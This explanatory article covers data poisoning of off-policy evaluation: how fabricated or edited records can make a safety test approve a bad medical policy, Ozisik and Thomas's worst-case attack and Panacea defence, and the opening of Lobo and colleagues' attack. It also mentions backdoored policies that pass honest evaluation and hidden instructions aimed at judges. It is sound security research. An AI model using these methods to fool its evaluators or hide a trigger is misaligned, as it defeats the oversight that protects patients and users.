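# Data poisoning of policies and evaluators in reinforcement learning: how corrupted data can change approval decisions

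## How recorded data decide whether a policy is approved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. The program learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Before a hospital or company uses a new policy, it usually wants to estimate how well the policy will do, and often the only data it has for this are records of past decisions and their results. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of such records. It can make a bad policy look fit for use or a good one look unfit, and it can also change which policy the program learns.

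Blood sugar often rises after heart surgery, and intensive-care staff adjust insulin through the day. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents GLUCOSE, a policy that recommends an insulin dose for each hour of the first day. The team trained it on the records of 5,228 past patients at one hospital. They then evaluated it on the records of 920 other patients from the same hospital and 649 from a separate multi-hospital database, without giving any patient insulin based on its recommendations.

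Old records are therefore used both to train the policy and to evaluate it. Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the one whose estimated score on the 920 patients had the highest lower bound of its 95% confidence interval. That model scored 0.0, against −1.29 for the clinicians who had treated the patients (higher is better). On the outside patients the gap was much smaller, with −0.63 for the model and −1.02 for the clinicians. The outside scores are probably the better guide, because the same 920 records were used both to select the model and to score it. Desman and colleagues also had panels of specialists review the doses, and they want a silent deployment and a clinical trial before anyone relies on the system. Recorded data thus determined which of the 200 models went forward, but the final decision does not rest on them alone.

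This order of work is common in medicine. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a half-trained policy cannot be allowed to experiment on patients, so learning from a fixed set of treatment histories may be the only way to use reinforcement learning there.

### Estimating one policy from another's records

A trajectory is the record of one episode: the situations, actions and rewards in order. For GLUCOSE an episode is a patient's first 24 hours. The situation is a set of more than 70 measurements, the action is the hourly dose, and the reward depends on the blood glucose level, from +0.2 inside the target range down to −1 for readings far outside it, less a small penalty for large doses. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually discounted:

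$$g=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. GLUCOSE sets $\gamma$ to 0.67, so a reward three hours ahead counts about 30% as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy is the average return it would achieve.

The behaviour policy is the one in use when the data were recorded, here the clinicians' dosing habits. The evaluation policy is the new one up for approval. Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of the evaluation policy from data recorded under the behaviour policy. This is difficult because the data only include what happened after the clinicians' doses, and the new policy would often have given different ones. Among the 920 test patients, the two policies agreed exactly only 27.3% of the time.

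An evaluator uses data to judge a policy. Desman and colleagues used fitted Q evaluation, which trains a second model to predict the return from giving a particular dose in a particular situation and following the new policy afterward. The target for each prediction is the recorded reward plus the model's own discounted prediction for the next hour, and the fitting repeats until the predictions settle. Because this evaluator is trained on the records, errors in them can carry over into its predictions.

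Importance sampling takes another route and leaves the recorded returns as they are, but counts some of them more heavily than others. Let $P_b(\tau)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under the behaviour policy and $P_e(\tau)$ its probability under the evaluation policy. The value of the evaluation policy is a sum over all possible trajectories, and multiplying and dividing each term by $P_b(\tau)$ leaves it unchanged:

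$$V_e=\sum_{\tau}P_e(\tau)\,g(\tau)=\sum_{\tau}P_b(\tau)\,\frac{P_e(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}\,g(\tau)$$

The right-hand side is an average over trajectories that the behaviour policy produces, which are the ones in the file. The fraction is the importance weight, $w$. An analyst can compute it without knowing how patients respond to insulin, because the response probabilities are the same above and below the line and cancel. What remains is a product over the steps of the episode, with $\pi_e$ and $\pi_b$ for the two policies' action probabilities:

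$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The estimate is the average of $w_i g_i$ over the $n$ recorded trajectories. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) notes that this estimate is unbiased only if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action the evaluation policy might take. Otherwise the recorded data contain nothing about the missing actions.

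A small invented case shows the arithmetic. An episode lasts two hours, and in each hour the policy gives a large or a small dose. The large dose always brings the patient into range and the small one never does, and the return is the share of hours in range. The current policy gives the large dose with probability 0.2, the new one with probability 0.6. Suppose that 25 recorded episodes fall exactly in the proportions one would expect:

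| Doses in the two hours | Records | Return | Probability, current policy | Probability, new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 9 |
| One of each | 8 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.5 |
| Small, small | 16 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The plain average of the returns is 0.2, the value of the current policy. The weighted returns add up to 9 for the single record in the top row and 6 for the eight below it, so the estimate for the new policy is 15/25, or 0.6, which is correct. But the record in the top row supplies 60% of the total, and without it the other 24 records would have given an estimate of 0.25.

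A common remedy is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_{i}w_i\,g_i}{\sum_{i}w_i}$$

Without the top record this gives 0.375, which is still wrong but less so. The weighted form is biased in small samples but tends to be more accurate in practice. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2021) found this in a comparison of 33 evaluators in eight simulated environments, though no method or family of methods was best throughout. The paper also notes that off-policy evaluation has no validation signal for tuning the methods. Outside a simulator, the first real check on an estimate may come when the policy it was used to justify is deployed.

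The choice of evaluator can reverse the verdict on a policy even without data poisoning. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (2024) describes a policy for dosing a sedative in intensive care. On the internal test set, fitted Q evaluation scored the new policy at 0.390 and the clinicians at −0.051. Weighted importance sampling reversed the order, with scores of −0.475 for the new policy and 0.283 for the clinicians. Its weights were so uneven that 2,531 admissions carried about as much information as 3.33 equally weighted ones, and the interval around the new policy's score ran from −3.197 to 1.222. On outside patients, both methods favoured the new policy, but the effective sample was again small, at eight admissions.

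### The approval rule and its margin

Because a single estimate can be so far off, careful users compute a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true value exceeds with high probability. They approve the policy if that bound is at least the value of the policy already in use. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) calls this check the safety test. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (2023) applies the same reasoning to patients with sepsis, comparing the 95% lower bound for the learned policy with the average reward that the clinicians obtained. When there are several candidates, users typically take the one with the highest lower bound and keep the current policy if no bound beats its value, a procedure described in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement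 Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015).

One standard way to compute the bound is the Hoeffding inequality. Write $X_i=w_i g_i$ for the weighted return of record $i$, let $b$ be the largest value that $X_i$ could possibly take (the smallest being zero), and let $\delta$ be the tolerated chance of error, typically 0.05 or 0.01. For independent records, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V_e\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_i\;-\;b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

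The first term on the right is the ordinary importance-sampling estimate and the second is a safety margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many records. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% widens it by only about a quarter. The margin depends most on $b$, the largest weighted return that could occur, and grows in proportion to it even if no weighted return in the data is close to that size.

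In the two-hour example, $b$ is 9, and 25 records give a margin of about 2.2 around an estimate of 0.6. The lower bound is therefore −1.6, which is uninformative because the true value must lie between 0 and 1. If the average stayed at 0.6, the new policy would need about 760 records to pass, although it is three times as good as the current one. Longer episodes make the bound much looser because the weights multiply across steps. With a ratio of three at each of twenty steps, the largest weight is about 3.5 billion.

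Thomas and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulated task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. With 100,000 trajectories of up to twenty steps, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the Hoeffding lower bound was −5,831,000. Their method raised the bound to 0.154 by capping the weighted returns at a threshold chosen from a separate portion of the data. Capping large values can only lower an average, so a lower bound for the capped returns also holds for the original ones. Student's t-test is a less strict alternative that treats the average as roughly normally distributed. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) follows earlier usage in calling policies that pass this test "semi-safe", because that assumption may be false. The test is least reliable when weighted returns have a long upper tail, as they often do.

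All of these calculations assume that the records came from the behaviour policy. The formula gives a fabricated trajectory with a weight of 9 the same influence as a genuine one with that weight. In weighted importance sampling, as Ozisik and Thomas point out, each normalized weight depends on all the others, so the terms are not independent and the Hoeffding guarantee does not strictly apply even to clean data.

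### Wrong verdicts and who gains from them

A false approval is when a policy worse than the required standard passes, and a false rejection is when a policy that meets the standard fails. With honest data and a valid bound, the approval rule limits the chance of approving a policy worse than the current one to at most $\delta$. It sets no such limit on false rejections. Ozisik and Thomas observe that a procedure that always kept the current policy would count as perfectly safe. The policy in the two-hour example, which fails on 25 records, is falsely rejected without any attack.

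A supplier whose contract depends on adoption gains from a false approval, as does anyone who wants the harm a bad policy would cause. A rival supplier gains from a false rejection, as might the owner of the system the new policy would replace. Ozisik and Thomas analyse only false approval, reasoning that false rejection merely prevents a good policy from being identified. That seems reasonable only where the current policy is adequate, which it often is not. One study that Desman and colleagues cite found that only 15% of patients had appropriate glucose control on the first day after heart surgery. Where care is that poor, rejecting a better policy also harms patients.

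Data can also be corrupted by accident. Ozisik and Thomas mention training data for sepsis treatment that came from doctors' handwritten notes, where a wrong drug or patient name is a realistic error. They study a worst-case attacker partly because an evaluator that withstands one will also withstand accidental errors of the same size.

### Learned evaluators and benchmarks

Language models are also policies, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action. Developers seldom approve them based on logged trajectories with known action probabilities. They may instead use a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons of paired answers to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers use its scores to train a policy and sometimes to choose between finished ones. They may also use a judge, which is a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs,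 or a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule and often an answer key. The approval rule may be as simple as a minimum score or a win rate above that of the current model. A false preference label acts less directly than a false trajectory in an importance-sampling estimate, because it first has to change what the reward model learns. If it does, the error can affect every policy the reward model later scores.

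### What an attacker can change

Policy poisoning corrupts the data from which a policy is learned, while evaluator poisoning corrupts the data used to compute or learn the verdict on that policy. An attacker can sometimes do both by altering a single database. For GLUCOSE, the team split one database 85 to 15 into 5,228 training patients and 920 test patients, so someone able to alter it before the split could have corrupted both sets. Corrupting the outside database would have required a separate intrusion.

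Some attackers can add records to the data, while others edit existing ones. Ozisik and Thomas, whose experiments include a simulated diabetes treatment, let their attacker add $k$ fabricated trajectories to the data for the safety test. An attacker who replaces $k$ existing trajectories faces a similar problem, because after deleting them it must still choose what to add. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who makes small changes to recorded situations or rewards. This attacker may push the estimate of a policy's performance in either direction, so that a bad policy passes or a good one fails.

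Such edits can work without changing the outcomes. Clinicians do not record the probability of choosing each dose, so analysts usually have to estimate the behaviour policy from the same file. Lobo and colleagues note that an attacker who distorts this estimate also distorts the importance weights and therefore the estimated value of the new policy. The recorded actions must be accurate for the same reason. Desman and colleagues excluded 4,838 patients from the outside database because the entries for insulin or for drugs that support the circulation were ambiguous, and they could not run off-policy evaluation where the insulin doses were unclear.

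Label flipping is a cruder attack in which the attacker changes an example's label but not its content, for instance by reversing which of two answers a person preferred. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that this requires no knowledge of the model, but that degrading the model's overall performance may require poisoning a large percentage of the samples.

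Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals, and grey-box attackers come in between. Ozisik and Thomas assume a white-box attacker who knows the dataset, both policies, the value of the current policy, the weighting method, the type of bound and the confidence level. Lobo and colleagues also assume a white-box attacker, and argue that this is realistic in health care, where developers often publish models so that others can vet them. The assumption suits a worst-case analysis, but such an analysis does not show how likely the attack is or how much damage a less informed attacker would do.

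Finally, the poisoning budget limits how many records the attacker may add or change, and by how much. Ozisik and Thomas set this budget at $k$. Lobo and colleagues limit both the share of recorded steps the attacker may alter and the size of each change, so that the altered records do not stand out as anomalies. Results under different budgets are not directly comparable, because one invented trajectory with an extreme weight may change the estimate more than slight edits to many ordinary ones. In the two-hour example, adding a second copy of the top record raises the ordinary estimate from 0.60 to 0.92 and the weighted estimate to 0.71.

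Poisoning corrupts the data used to train a model, whereas what Vassilev and colleagues call evasion alters the inputs to a finished model. In an evasion attack, someone might hide an instruction in an answer to get a better score from a judge. The judge itself is unchanged and behaves normally once the altered answer is removed. A judge trained on poisoned data, however, can misjudge answers that nobody has tampered with. Backdoors combine both kinds of attack, because they require poisoned training data and a particular cue, the trigger, in a later input. A policy with a backdoor can therefore behave well throughout an honest evaluation if the trigger never appears.

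Vassilev and colleagues observe that poisoning which degrades a model on all inputs usually shows up in standard performance measures. That protection depends on clean test data, so an attacker who can tamper with the evaluator's data can remove it.

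## Mathematical analysis of fabricated records in a safety test

Ozisik and Thomas calculated how many fabricated trajectories an attacker must add to honest evaluation data before a safety test approves a policy worse than the current one. With 1,500 genuine trajectories, the worse policy passed after 49 fabricated ones were added if the test used ordinary importance sampling, and after one if it used weighted importance sampling. They proved how far such additions can move the test result and simulated two tasks.

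### What the safety test guarantees

The tests in question belong to Seldonian algorithms, which let a user state a requirement and choose how small the chance of violating it must be. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, a software package for building such algorithms, traces them to a 2019 report in *Science* and gives insulin dosing and sepsis treatment among its examples. In reinforcement learning the usual requirement is that the new policy do at least as well as the current one. Write $V_b$ for the value of the current policy, which the analysis treats as known, $D$ for the data, and $a(D)$ for the policy that algorithm $a$ returns. The guarantee is

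$$\Pr\big(V(a(D))\ge V_b\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the Seldonian guarantee as more conservative than conformal methods, which keep the average loss below a chosen level, but also as better protection against the worst outcomes.

In the algorithms Ozisik and Thomas describe on their poster, *Security Analysis of Safe & Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, one part of the data is used to select a candidate policy and a separate part is used to test its safety. If the candidate fails, the current policy stays in place. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) calls this outcome "no solution found" and illustrates it with a simulated diabetes patient, who then keeps the insulin settings chosen by a doctor. A version of the algorithm with a less strict guarantee sometimes found new settings after one month of data and almost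 always did after six.

### Measuring security against added records

The attacker in this analysis adds $k$ trajectories to the $n$ genuine ones in the safety data. The candidate policy is already fixed, and it really is worse than the current one. Let $L(D)$ be the lower confidence bound that the test computes from data $D$, and let $m(D,k)$ be the data after the attacker has applied strategy $m$. Ozisik and Thomas call a test α-secure if, for every possible strategy,

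$$\Pr\big(L(m(D,k))\ge V_b+\alpha\big)<\delta$$

Suppose the analyst raises the pass mark by $\alpha$. The test is $\alpha$-secure if the worse policy's chance of reaching the raised mark stays below $\delta$ for every choice of $k$ added trajectories. A test that is secure at a smaller $\alpha$ is more robust, because the analyst can offset the attack by raising the mark less. Every test is secure if $\alpha$ is infinite, since nothing can then pass, so only the smallest value that works is informative.

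This definition presupposes a test that keeps its promise on honest data. Tests based on weighted importance sampling do not qualify, because the Hoeffding guarantee does not strictly apply to them. To include them anyway, Ozisik and Thomas defined quasi-α-security, which compares the attacked test with the same test on clean data:

$$\Pr\big(L(m(D,k))\ge V_b+\alpha\big)\le\Pr\big(L(D)\ge V_b\big)$$

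Quasi-α-security only means that, once the analyst has raised the pass mark, the attacked test wrongly approves a policy no more often than the clean test does. If the clean test wrongly approves a policy 10% of the time, the attacked test may too.

### The most damaging record

Ozisik and Thomas prove that, for both estimators, the lower bound never falls as the weight and return of the added record increase. The attacker should therefore maximize both. The largest return is 1, because the analysis scales all returns to between 0 and 1. To maximize the weight, the attacker finds the situation and action with the highest ratio of the new policy's probability to the current policy's. If that ratio is above 1, the attacker repeats the same situation and action for the whole episode, which multiplies the weight by the ratio at every step. Any different record would have a lower weight or return,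 so an attacker who can add $k$ records does best by adding $k$ copies of this one.

In the two-hour example, the most damaging record has two large doses, a weight of 9 and a return of 1. In longer tasks, the most damaging record may describe something impossible, such as a patient whose condition stays exactly the same all day while the treatment receives the highest possible score. Ozisik and Thomas argue that an analyst generally cannot recognize such a record, because the analyst does not know how the environment behaves and real but rare events can look just as strange. They acknowledge that specialists in particular fields may be able to rule out impossible trajectories.

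### How far the lower bound can move

With ordinary importance sampling, $k$ copies of the worst record change the lower bound in two ways. They raise the average, and they slightly narrow the safety margin because the file is now longer. Let $w_{\max}$ be the largest possible weight and $\bar X$ the average weighted return of the genuine records. The total increase is

$$\frac{k}{n+k}\big(w_{\max}-\bar X\big)+w_{\max}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}\right)$$

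This is largest when every genuine return is zero. Setting $\bar X=0$ gives the limit that Ozisik and Thomas report for ordinary importance sampling:

$$\alpha'_{\text{IS}}=w_{\max}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\frac{k}{n+k}\right)$$

The weighted estimate cannot exceed 1, so its safety margin does not grow with $w_{\max}$. With $w_{\min}$ for the smallest possible weight, the corresponding limit is

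$$\alpha'_{\text{WIS}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\frac{k\,w_{\max}}{w_{\min}+k\,w_{\max}}$$

A test is secure, or quasi-secure in the weighted case, for any $\alpha$ at least this large. The prime marks an upper bound on the smallest such $\alpha$. Finding the smallest $\alpha$ exactly would require knowing which datasets the current policy can produce, so Ozisik and Thomas take the worst case over datasets that any policy could produce.

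In the two-hour example, with 25 genuine records, one added record and $\delta=0.05$, the formula for ordinary importance sampling limits the increase in the bound to 0.39, and the actual increase is 0.37. The weighted formula gives a much looser limit of 0.98, as the actual increase is only 0.11. Most of this gap arises because the weighted formula assumes a dataset in which every weight except one is zero. Every trajectory in the example has a weight of at least 0.25, so the increase could be at most about 0.60 for any set of 25 records.

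For long episodes, the limit for ordinary importance sampling can be extremely large, while the weighted limit is at most slightly above 1. An increase of 1 is enough to make the worst possible policy look like the best. Ozisik and Thomas suggest that an analyst choosing between two candidate policies might prefer the one with the lower limit. They add that the analysis extends to other bounds, such as Azuma's and Bernstein's.

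### The grid-world and diabetes experiments

The limits show how far a bound can rise, but whether a bad policy passes also depends on how far below the pass mark it started. Ozisik and Thomas tested this in two simulators. In the grid-world, a program moves across a three-by-three grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by the number of steps taken.

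The diabetes task used a Python version of an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. An insulin pump calculates the dose before a meal using two settings, CR, which adjusts the dose for the carbohydrate in the meal, and CF, which adjusts it for high blood glucose. Each policy is a pair of triangular probability distributions, one for each setting. A record consists of one draw of the two settings and the resulting return, which is lower the further blood glucose strays from its best level. Because each record contains one decision, the attacker only has to find the pair of settings with the largest ratio of probabilities and claim a return of 1 for it.

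For each task, the team chose a current policy and a worse new one, and estimated their true values by running each policy 10,000 times. The current and new policies' values were 0.797 and 0.728 in the grid-world, and 0.218 and 0.145 in the diabetes task. The team then generated 1,500 trajectories under the current policy, added increasing numbers of fabricated ones, and compared the lower bound, averaged over 750 trials, with the current policy's value. The worse policy passed the test in about 0% of trials before the average bound exceeded that value and in about 100% afterwards.

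In both tasks, the crossing came at 49 fabricated trajectories with ordinary importance sampling and at one with the weighted form. The 49 trajectories make up 3.2% of the resulting file. Ozisik and Thomas compare that amount to a morning of data from an incorrectly set insulin pump. The comparison is fair for the number of records but probably not for their effect, since an incorrectly set pump would be unlikely to produce perfect returns at exactly the settings with the largest weight.

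### Where the number 49 comes from

It may seem odd that two such different tasks give the same answer. A short calculation explains it. With ordinary importance sampling, the worse policy passes when

$$\frac{n\bar X+k\,w_{\max}}{n+k}-w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}\;\ge\;V_b$$

Divide both sides by $w_{\max}$. If the largest weight is enormous, the terms containing $\bar X$ and $V_b$ become negligible, and $w_{\max}$ itself cancels from what remains:

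$$\frac{k}{n+k}\ge\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad k\ge\sqrt{\frac{(n+k)\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}$$

With $n=1{,}500$ and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is about 48.2, so 48 additions fall just short and 49 are enough. Ozisik and Thomas do not state which $\delta$ the experiments used, but it was almost certainly 0.05, because the other usual choice, 0.01, would have required 60 additions. The calculation uses no information about insulin, grids or the quality of either policy. With the true values put back into the inequality, 49 additions are enough once the largest weight exceeds about 170 in the grid-world or about 145 in the diabetes task. The largest weight in the grid-world was far above 170, and the paper plots lower bounds on a scale that runs to $3\times10^{29}$.

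The number of fabricated records needed grows only with the square root of the size of the file:

| Genuine trajectories | Additions needed at δ = 0.05 | Share of the final file |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16 | 9.6% |
| 1,500 | 49 | 3.2% |
| 15,000 | 151 | 1.0% |
| 150,000 | about 475 | 0.3% |

A larger dataset dilutes the attack, but it also shrinks the safety margin, which is all the attacker has to overcome. A hospital with a hundred times as much data therefore loses its protection when the share of false records is about a tenth as large.

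The same arithmetic shows that this test was of little use before the attack. With 1,500 clean records, the margin is 3.16% of the largest weight. If that weight is above about 32, the margin exceeds 1, and even a perfect policy with a correctly estimated value has a negative lower bound. An answer of exactly 49 implies a much larger weight. The attack made the test approve a bad policy, but the clean test had not identified that policy as worse. In both experiments, it would have rejected practically every policy, good or bad.

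Such an attack should also be easy to notice. Importance weights average about 1 on honest data, and in the two-hour example the three weights, multiplied by the probabilities of their trajectories, add up to exactly 1. Because no return exceeds 1, a policy can pass only if the average weight is at least the pass mark plus the margin. When the largest weight is 1,000, that minimum is about 32. Honest data would produce an average that high in at most about one file in 32, so an analyst who checked the average weight would have good reason to investigate.

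### Why one record defeats the weighted test

On clean data, the weighted test has a margin of only about 0.03, so the worse policy in the grid-world has a lower bound of roughly 0.70, below the pass mark of 0.797. In the diabetes task, the bound is about 0.11 and the pass mark is 0.218. A grid-world policy with a value of 0.83 would have a reasonable chance of approval on clean data, so someone might use this test in practice.

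It also means the attacker has to raise the bound by only about 0.1. A fabricated record with a very large weight pulls the estimate, which is a weighted average, toward its own return of 1. If the genuine weights add up to 1,500, as they would on average, one record is enough if its weight exceeds about 210 in the diabetes task or about 880 in the grid-world. The average weight is a weaker warning sign here, because one record with a weight of 880 raises it only from 1 to about 1.6.

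Ozisik and Thomas warn twice against ranking the two estimators on these results. The weighted form seems better in their formulas, where its limit is close to 1, but ordinary importance sampling seems better in their experiments, where it withstood 48 fabricated records. Neither comparison accounts for all the relevant factors, which include the true difference between the policies and the accuracy of the estimate on clean data. The weighted test fails after one fabricated record largely because it is accurate enough for its bound on clean data to lie near the pass mark. Lobo and colleagues found weighted importance sampling among the more robust methods under a different attack, which makes small edits to existing records.

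### Panacea and the cost of capping weights

Ozisik and Thomas propose a defence called Panacea, after the Greek goddess of healing. It computes the importance weights as usual and reduces every weight above a cap $c$ to $c$. The most damaging record then counts as $c$ instead of $w_{\max}$. An attacker who knows about the defence gains nothing, because the same record is still the best one to add. Analysts already cap weights on honest data to obtain tighter bounds, but Panacea chooses the cap from the number of false records the user expects and the increase $\alpha$ the user will tolerate. For ordinary importance sampling the cap is

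$$c_{\text{IS}}=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\dfrac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\dfrac{k}{n+k}}$$

With $n=1{,}500$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the cap is about 148 against one fabricated trajectory, because the difference between the square roots is about 0.00001 and the last term is 0.00067. Against fifty, these values rise to 0.0005 and 0.0323, and the cap falls to about 3. The guarantee holds only if the user's value of $k$ is at least the true number of fabricated trajectories. If the user sets $k=1$ and the data contain fifty, the attacker can raise the lower bound by up to 4.8 instead of 0.1.

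In the experiments, Panacea received the actual number of fabricated trajectories. Each entry below is the number of added trajectories after which the worse policy passed, and "none" means it did not pass within the 150 additions plotted.

| Task and estimator | No cap | Smallest α tested | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world, ordinary | 49 | none (α = 0.1) | 68 | 55 | 50 |
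| Diabetes, ordinary | 49 | none (α = 0.1) | 59 | 53 | 49 |
| Grid-world, weighted | 1 | none (α = 0.01) | none | none | not tested |
| Diabetes, weighted | 1 | 65 (α = 0.01) | 65 | 1 | not tested |

A strict setting clearly makes the attack harder, while a permissive one leaves the cap so high that it has almost no effect. The failures at 59 and 68 additions are consistent with the proof, because $\alpha$-security applies to a pass mark raised by $\alpha$, and the experiments compared the bound with the original mark. With $\alpha=0.5$ in the grid-world, the full guarantee would require a pass mark of about 1.3, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

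Both experiments used a new policy that deserved rejection, so they measured only false approvals. Ozisik and Thomas acknowledge that a lower cap makes Panacea more likely to keep the current policy, but they do not measure how often it rejects a better policy.

Capping lowers the estimate for a good policy because it discounts the records in which the new policy's preferred actions led to good results. With a cap of 3, the estimate for the new policy in the two-hour example falls from 0.60 to 0.36. But a lower cap also narrows the Hoeffding margin. With 1,500 records, the margin is about 4.7 at the cap of 148, so no policy could realistically pass, and about 0.1 at the cap of 3. Even at the lower cap, a new policy in the grid-world would need a capped estimate of about 0.99 out of 1, which is the sum of the margin, the current value of 0.797 and the tolerated increase of 0.1. The diabetes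 task leaves more room, but the estimate would still have to reach about 0.41, nearly twice the value of the current policy.

The cost is much higher with weighted importance sampling. The cap in that case is

$$c_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{w_{\min}(\alpha-d)}{k(1-\alpha+d)},\qquad d=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}$$

For any $\alpha$ up to 0.5, this cap is below the smallest possible weight, so Panacea reduces every weight in the file to the same number and the weighted average becomes the plain average of the recorded returns. That average estimates the value of the current policy and contains no information about the new one. In the two-hour example with $\alpha=0.1$ and one expected fake, the cap is 0.026, far below the smallest weight of 0.25, and the estimate for the new policy on the original 25 records drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the current policy's value.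 The test would then compare the current policy's estimated value, minus a safety margin, with the current policy's value, so it would almost always reject the new policy, however good it was.

This probably explains the results in the table. If all the weights are equal, the cap no longer meaningfully depends on $\alpha$, which is consistent with the diabetes task giving 65 at both 0.01 and 0.5. The fabricated records would then have to raise the plain average by the width of the margin. The formula gives about 62 additions for the diabetes task and about 250 for the grid-world, which is beyond the range of the plot. The cap is severe because the limit for the weighted estimator is loose, so a tighter analysis of the worst dataset might allow a more useful cap.

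Users also have to choose $k$ and $\alpha$. For $k$, Ozisik and Thomas suggest using known error rates of the software that processes the data. This may work for accidental errors, but an attacker can add enough records to exceed the usual error rate. For $\alpha$, they suggest using specialist knowledge of how much good and bad policies differ in the field.

### Objections and later work

NeurIPS, which accepted the paper in 2020, published its four reviews. One reviewer asked how much worse Ozisik and Thomas's worst case is than the errors in real datasets, and doubted that the defence was worth the effort without an answer. The paper does not provide one. A test that can withstand an attacker will also withstand accidents of the same size, as the paper argues, but this does not show that an undefended test would fail under ordinary errors. Forty-nine random mistakes would seldom all have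 the largest possible weight and a perfect return.

Another reviewer found it odd that the study left out attacks on how the new policy is chosen. Ozisik and Thomas reply in the paper that such attacks would make bad candidates more frequent without changing the security of the test, which they define for a policy that is already bad. This is correct by definition, but a hospital would still want to know how often bad policies reach the test, because the overall rate of false approvals depends on it. The same reviewer pointed out that some methods, to which the analysis does not apply, offer similar guarantees without a safety test, and guessed that they would not be robust at all.

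Reviewers also questioned the requirement for a known bound on $k$, and asked what a value of $\alpha$ above 1 could mean when returns cannot exceed 1. Ozisik and Thomas acknowledge in the published paper that only values between 0 and 1 give a meaningful guarantee. The chair who recommended accepting the paper asked them to tell casual readers that a mathematical safety guarantee does not replace medical oversight, and they added a statement saying so.

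Most later research has addressed corrupted data in other ways. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) protects the learning stage. It adds random noise during training and computes a lower bound on the reward that the learned policy will still earn if an attacker has altered up to a given number of trajectories or individual steps. It also measures how much the defense reduces performance on clean data, which the Panacea experiments did not. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running task, the average reward was 96.47 without the noise and 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at three increasing noise levels.

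Other work makes the evaluator less sensitive to extreme values. *Online Estimation and Inference for Robust Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a loss function that limits the influence of any one outlying reward, even when an adversary chooses the corruption in response to the trajectory so far. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) studies temporal-difference learning, which updates its predictions of future reward after each step. The paper's method splits the observations into groups and takes the median of the group averages, so that a few corrupted groups cannot determine the result. If each reward has a probability $\epsilon$ of being corrupted, the method's mean-square error has one term that shrinks as data accumulate and another, proportional to $\epsilon$, that does not. The paper proves that no algorithm can avoid the second term.

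Neither method can directly replace Panacea, because both deal with false rewards, whereas the attack on the safety test relies mainly on large importance weights. The lower limit on error nevertheless suggests that the Hoeffding margin is inadequate when a fixed share of the records may be false, because the margin shrinks toward zero as the number of records grows, while the error an attacker can cause does not. An approval rule for such data would need an additional allowance that remains however many records the analyst collects.

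## Simulation experiments on small changes to the evaluation data

An attacker who cannot add fabricated patients to a hospital's database may still be able to alter existing entries. Lobo and colleagues studied this kind of attack, which they call DOPE (data poisoning attacks on off-policy evaluation), in a paper first published in 2022. They slightly changed some of the situations recorded in simulated datasets, left every action and reward alone, and measured how much a policy's estimated value changed. In a simulated HIV task, one type of estimate changed by more than 340% and another hardly changed.

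### How the attack chooses its edits

The attacker may edit at most a share $\alpha$ of the $n$ recorded steps, and no single edit may be larger than $\varepsilon$. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with $\alpha$-security.) Let $\Psi$ be the recorded situations, $\Delta$ the edits, $\theta$ the settings of the model that the evaluator fits to the data, $L$ its fitting error, and $\rho$ the resulting estimate of the policy's value. To push the estimate up, the attacker solves

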